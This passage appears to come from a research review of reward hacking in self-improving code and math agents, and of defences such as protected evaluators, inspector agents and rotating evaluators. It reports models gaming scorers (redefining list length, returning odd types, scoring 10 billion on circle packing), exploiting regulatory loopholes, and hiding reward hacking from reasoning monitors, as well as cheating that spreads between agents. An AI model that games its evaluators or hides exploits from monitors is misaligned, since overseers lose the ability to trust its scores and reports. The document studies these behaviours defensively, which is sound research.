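KernelBench, a benchmark for the same kind of task, has been gamed in several similar ways. Stanford University's *KernelBench v0.1* lists programs that call an existing library instead of containing new GPU code, programs that contain such code but never run it, and programs that compute nothing and pass because of how the evaluator reuses memory. The update made the tests more robust and added guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. This guidance is useful because people can spot an implausible result without understanding the exploit behind it.

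Scorers that can be gamed are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Frontier models could game 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. If an agent honestly solves half of all tasks, and the gameable tasks are spread evenly, gaming the ones it didn't solve would add about 8 percentage points to its score, which is about the size of the gains many self-improvement loops report.

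One way to detect such inflation without reading the code is to score it twice. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents improve GPU kernels and algorithms against a proxy that takes little compute, while the researchers evaluate the code on realistic tasks that the agents cannot access. If the proxy score rises but the realistic score doesn't, that suggests gaming or overfitting.

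### What mathematicians met in AlphaEvolve

The largest record of exploits in everyday use comes from *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which followed 11 mathematicians as they ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months on research problems they chose. For each experiment, the user supplies a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluation function, usually with help from an assistant. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function.

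Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure pattern but give no count. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." One program defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. Others returned an unexpected data type that caused the evaluation function to give a high score.

The programs could be more than a thousand lines long, so users rarely found exploits by reading them. Instead, they looked at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs had constructed, or checked whether the score was rising believably. Looking at pictures works well in geometry or combinatorics, where an expert can often see that a construction is wrong, but a coding agent's harness has no equivalent picture to check.

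The developers' main defence was a critique agent, a language model that checks the set-up for known weaknesses before the search begins. Its prompt included common patterns the team had collected during development. The agent was good at catching those patterns, but new exploits still commonly appeared during evolution.

The critique agent reviews the evaluation function rather than the candidates, so candidates can't gain by fooling it, as they could with an inspector that works during the search. But selection still rewards candidates that exploit any loophole the agent missed, and the agent will tend to miss unfamiliar ones.

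Users closed the remaining loopholes by hand. They ran a short experiment, watched what it did, repaired the evaluation function and started again. Some added a second measure as a cross-check, such as the best score among programs with no violations. Several participants published papers on what they found, so the approach can work, but it takes a lot of effort, and these users did not face strict limits on computing time.

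### Putting the scorer out of reach

The most basic defence is to keep the evaluator where the system cannot edit it. None of these studies compared a protected evaluator with an unprotected one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The AlphaEvolve study shows that the evaluator's inputs need protection too. The redefined list changed what the evaluator received but left the evaluator itself intact, much as the missing markers did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

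*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) describes an environment that protects some of the conditions of its test from being changed. The environment is based on a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in the shortest time. A second language model may rewrite any part of the training program, but when the program runs, the environment restores its own values for the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation texts. It also supplies its own loss function, which measures the small model's prediction errors, and prevents changes to the rules about which parts of the text the small model may look at.

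The best of about 900 programs finished in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the record at the time. Jin and colleagues did not run the search without these protections, so the result does not show how many exploits the protections prevented. They acknowledge that the protections also stop the search from finding a better way to calculate the loss.

Injecting the values has an advantage over detecting forbidden edits because selection then doesn't favour candidates that make such edits or hide them. A candidate may still contain code that swaps the validation data, but the environment overrides it, so the edit doesn't raise the score. Selection still favours exploits of anything the environment doesn't override.

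The score itself may be one of those places. During the search, Jin and colleagues ranked programs by

$$s = t_{step}\cdot\ell_{val}$$

where $t_{step}$ is the average time per training step, $\ell_{val}$ is the final validation loss, and lower is better. A program that processed less data per step could take more steps, each of them quicker, and so improve this score without finishing any sooner. Jin and colleagues report no such case, and they judged the final result by total training time. But no amount of protection for the inputs would fix a formula that rewards the wrong thing.

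### A second agent that inspects candidates

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested a defence that works during the search. Their system, Vesper, uses coding agents to evolve programs. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634.

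With no inspection, the top score in runs with the stronger of two models was above 10 billion. An honest packing can't come anywhere near that. The circles' total area is at most 1, so $\pi\sum r_i^2 \le 1$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Vesper defends against gaming with a second agent, running on the cheaper model, that reads each program after the scorer has run it. This agent judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scorer, and programs it flags cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setting twice with the same token budget. In some settings, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

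| Model | Database | Programs flagged | Best score with inspection | Best score without inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that stronger models need inspection more. The difference between these two models is clear, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Ishibashi and colleagues also write that inspection improved the stronger model's results, but its best scores with inspection at most tied those without it. Inspection uses tokens, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs with inspection on.

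The last column makes uninspected runs look better than they would in real use. Ishibashi and colleagues first removed every score above 3, which they could do because they knew roughly what a legitimate score would be, and then reported the better of two runs. Someone without that knowledge would have ended up with the program that scored 10 billion. For this task, a ceiling of 2.88 in the scorer would have caught the most extreme exploits without a second agent, but few tasks have a known ceiling.

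Selection favours programs that get past the inspector. In the setting with the database, the inspector flagged 92 programs per run. If it caught nine exploits out of ten, it missed about 10 per run. If even one of those outscores every legitimate program, the loop will keep choosing it as a parent, and its descendants will inherit an exploit that the inspector does not recognise. The real miss rate is unknown because the table counts programs the inspector flagged, not exploits a person confirmed.

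### Evaluators that change during the run

A fixed inspector gives the search a fixed target. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, replace the evaluator as the run goes on. Their system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and divides the search into epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator, itself an AI agent, grades the agents that perform the task.
2. The search also evolves rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject scientific papers.
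3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and grades earlier agents again when it needs to.

The third step is a baseline rule for evaluators. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true accuracy and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, the new evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ less accurate than the old one. The Two-Gate rule prevents any loss of accuracy by requiring the new evaluator's estimate to exceed the old one's by at least $2\eta$, but this system sets no such margin.

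The fourth step, deleting old scores, matters because they would otherwise keep influencing the search. When Iacob and colleagues kept them in a control run, the ranking of agents barely changed after the evaluator was replaced. Deleting scores requires extra evaluations, so the system replaces the evaluator less and less often. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, repeating all the deleted evaluations takes at most twice the original budget.

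The clearest test of a safeguard against gaming used agents that write scientific papers. The agents were meant to write good papers but were scored on whether an AI reviewer accepted them. A reviewer evolved without the safeguard accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so an agent could score well by appealing to that preference. The safeguard collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, then rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, about 30%, and agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

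That reviewer is more strict than discerning. Humans had accepted half of the papers in the anchor, and it accepted 32%. If it was right about 80% of them, then out of every 100 papers it rejected about 19 that humans had accepted and let through only one that they had rejected. The method makes such strictness likely because it rewards the reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers, whether or not they are good. As the AI writers improve, more of the rejections of their papers will be mistakes.

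The writers evolved under these reviewers did better with a panel of four AI reviewers, which accepted 38.8% of their papers, compared with 21.8% for writers evolved under a fixed reviewer with nearly the same amount of search. The gain extended beyond the reviewer from the same run, so the writers had not merely learned to score well with that one. But no human reviewer read any of the papers, so the gain could reflect better writing or skill at appealing to language models in general.

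Results that rest on outside evidence are a better guide. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the system's coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline's. The baseline had no AI code reviewer, so the gain could come from having one rather than from replacing it. On olympiad proofs, the best agent scored 4.33 points and a human-designed system scored 4.07 when the grading panel included the grader from the agent's own run. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

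Within an epoch, selection favours agents that the current evaluator scores highly. Replacing evaluators limits how long agents can exploit any one weakness, and the anchor keeps the evaluators from drifting. In a blog post on the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues admit that the anchor also limits the evaluation to what the known answers can already measure. If an exploit is absent from those cases, an evaluator isn't penalised for missing it until someone adds it.

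Closing loopholes one by one can also push the search towards subtler ones. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, rewarded a language model for strategies that scored well under 72 simulated sets of regulations. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the software added a rule against it, and later strategies that broke the rule earned nothing. The model kept finding loopholes, and each new rule redirected the search to ones that were harder to detect.

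Training the model's weights made this worse, but it also happened without training. Liu and colleagues built 32 of the simulations from real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward, rediscovered 61% of those loopholes, and an evolutionary search that left the weights unchanged found 53%. A loop that edits only prompts or code is therefore likely to find loopholes in its score too.

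One alternative is to attack and repair the scorer before using it for selection. Zhong and colleagues alternate between these two steps to make a benchmark's scorer harder to exploit. An exploit found at this stage can be fixed before any system that uses it is selected as a parent for later systems.

### Exploits that people can read

Selection by score can at least leave its exploits in plain language. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, applied GEPA, which keeps prompts that do best on at least one task, to three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

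- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned its reward by giving that answer.
- Users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreeing, but only with users who trusted AI uncritically.
- The model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own answer. A language model graded the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the mark.

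In general, the optimised prompts made the model game the reward more often and lowered its score on what Biddulph and Carroll actually wanted. Biddulph and Carroll then trained the same model on the same rewards with reinforcement learning. A language-model judge looked for a description of the exploit in GEPA's prompts and in the reasoning the trained models wrote before answering. Among models that gamed the reward often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the trained models' reasoning did. The prompts also tended to explain it in detail, while the reasoning mentioned it only in passing, if at all.

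An exploit written in a prompt is also easier to remove than one in trained weights, because someone can delete the instructions that cause it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model do this and keep the rest of the prompt. Gaming became less frequent, and performance on the intended task improved. However, they had told the model which exploit to look for, and an unknown one would be harder to remove.

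The experiment does not show how often ordinary selection would lead to such prompts. The models that wrote them seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, so in most runs Biddulph and Carroll explicitly asked for exploits. They found signs that the prompts are easier to monitor even without that request. They also chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which made the reasoning less likely to mention them. A prompt also might not mention bad behaviour that the model shows without being told to.

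GEPA selected prompts without regard to whether they revealed their exploit, so hiding it brought no advantage. A loop that discarded every prompt describing an exploit would favour prompts that produce the exploit indirectly. Biddulph and Carroll saw a few such prompts even without this selection pressure.

In a 2025 study recounted by Vaid, Baker and colleagues used a monitor to catch reward hacking in models' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimised strongly, the models kept gaming the tests but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. This is evidence for keeping an audit separate from selection.

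### Cheating that spreads between agents

Selection passes an exploit from parent to child, but agents can also copy exploits by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to give the tests special treatment and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

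Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These results come from several of them:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

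The last row shows that inspection can catch cheating without stopping it from spreading. The reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172, but a third of the agents that saw the cheat in the shared record went on to cheat. The record showed them a working method, even though the cheat was labeled "rejected".

Merely describing the acceptance rule to agents increased cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 comparable agents that weren't told. In many self-improvement loops, the proposer has access to its scores and information about what raises them, so its situation is close to that of the agents that were told.

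Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters after three rounds was 12%.

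Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted". Accepting a cheat can therefore do harm beyond letting in one bad candidate, because it makes later warnings less effective.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not). The gap shrank when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, to 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

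Vaid's agents did not modify themselves or breed, and every task had the same kind of flaw, so the rates will not carry over directly to a self-improvement loop. But exploits could spread the same way in many such loops. AlphaEvolve shows its language model earlier programs, and the Mendel Gödel Machine compares attempts by agents from different lines. In such systems, an accepted exploit becomes a worked example with a high score beside it. An archive that keeps several lines for variety may then end up with the same exploit in all of them, even though none inherited it.

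A cheat can still spread after the flagged candidate is barred from breeding if the proposer can read that candidate's code or logs. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread. Vesper already stores only programs that pass inspection, yet the share of flagged programs was twice as high when its agents could search the database. With two runs per setting, the difference may be chance, but it is also consistent with agents reading a few exploits that had slipped past the inspector.
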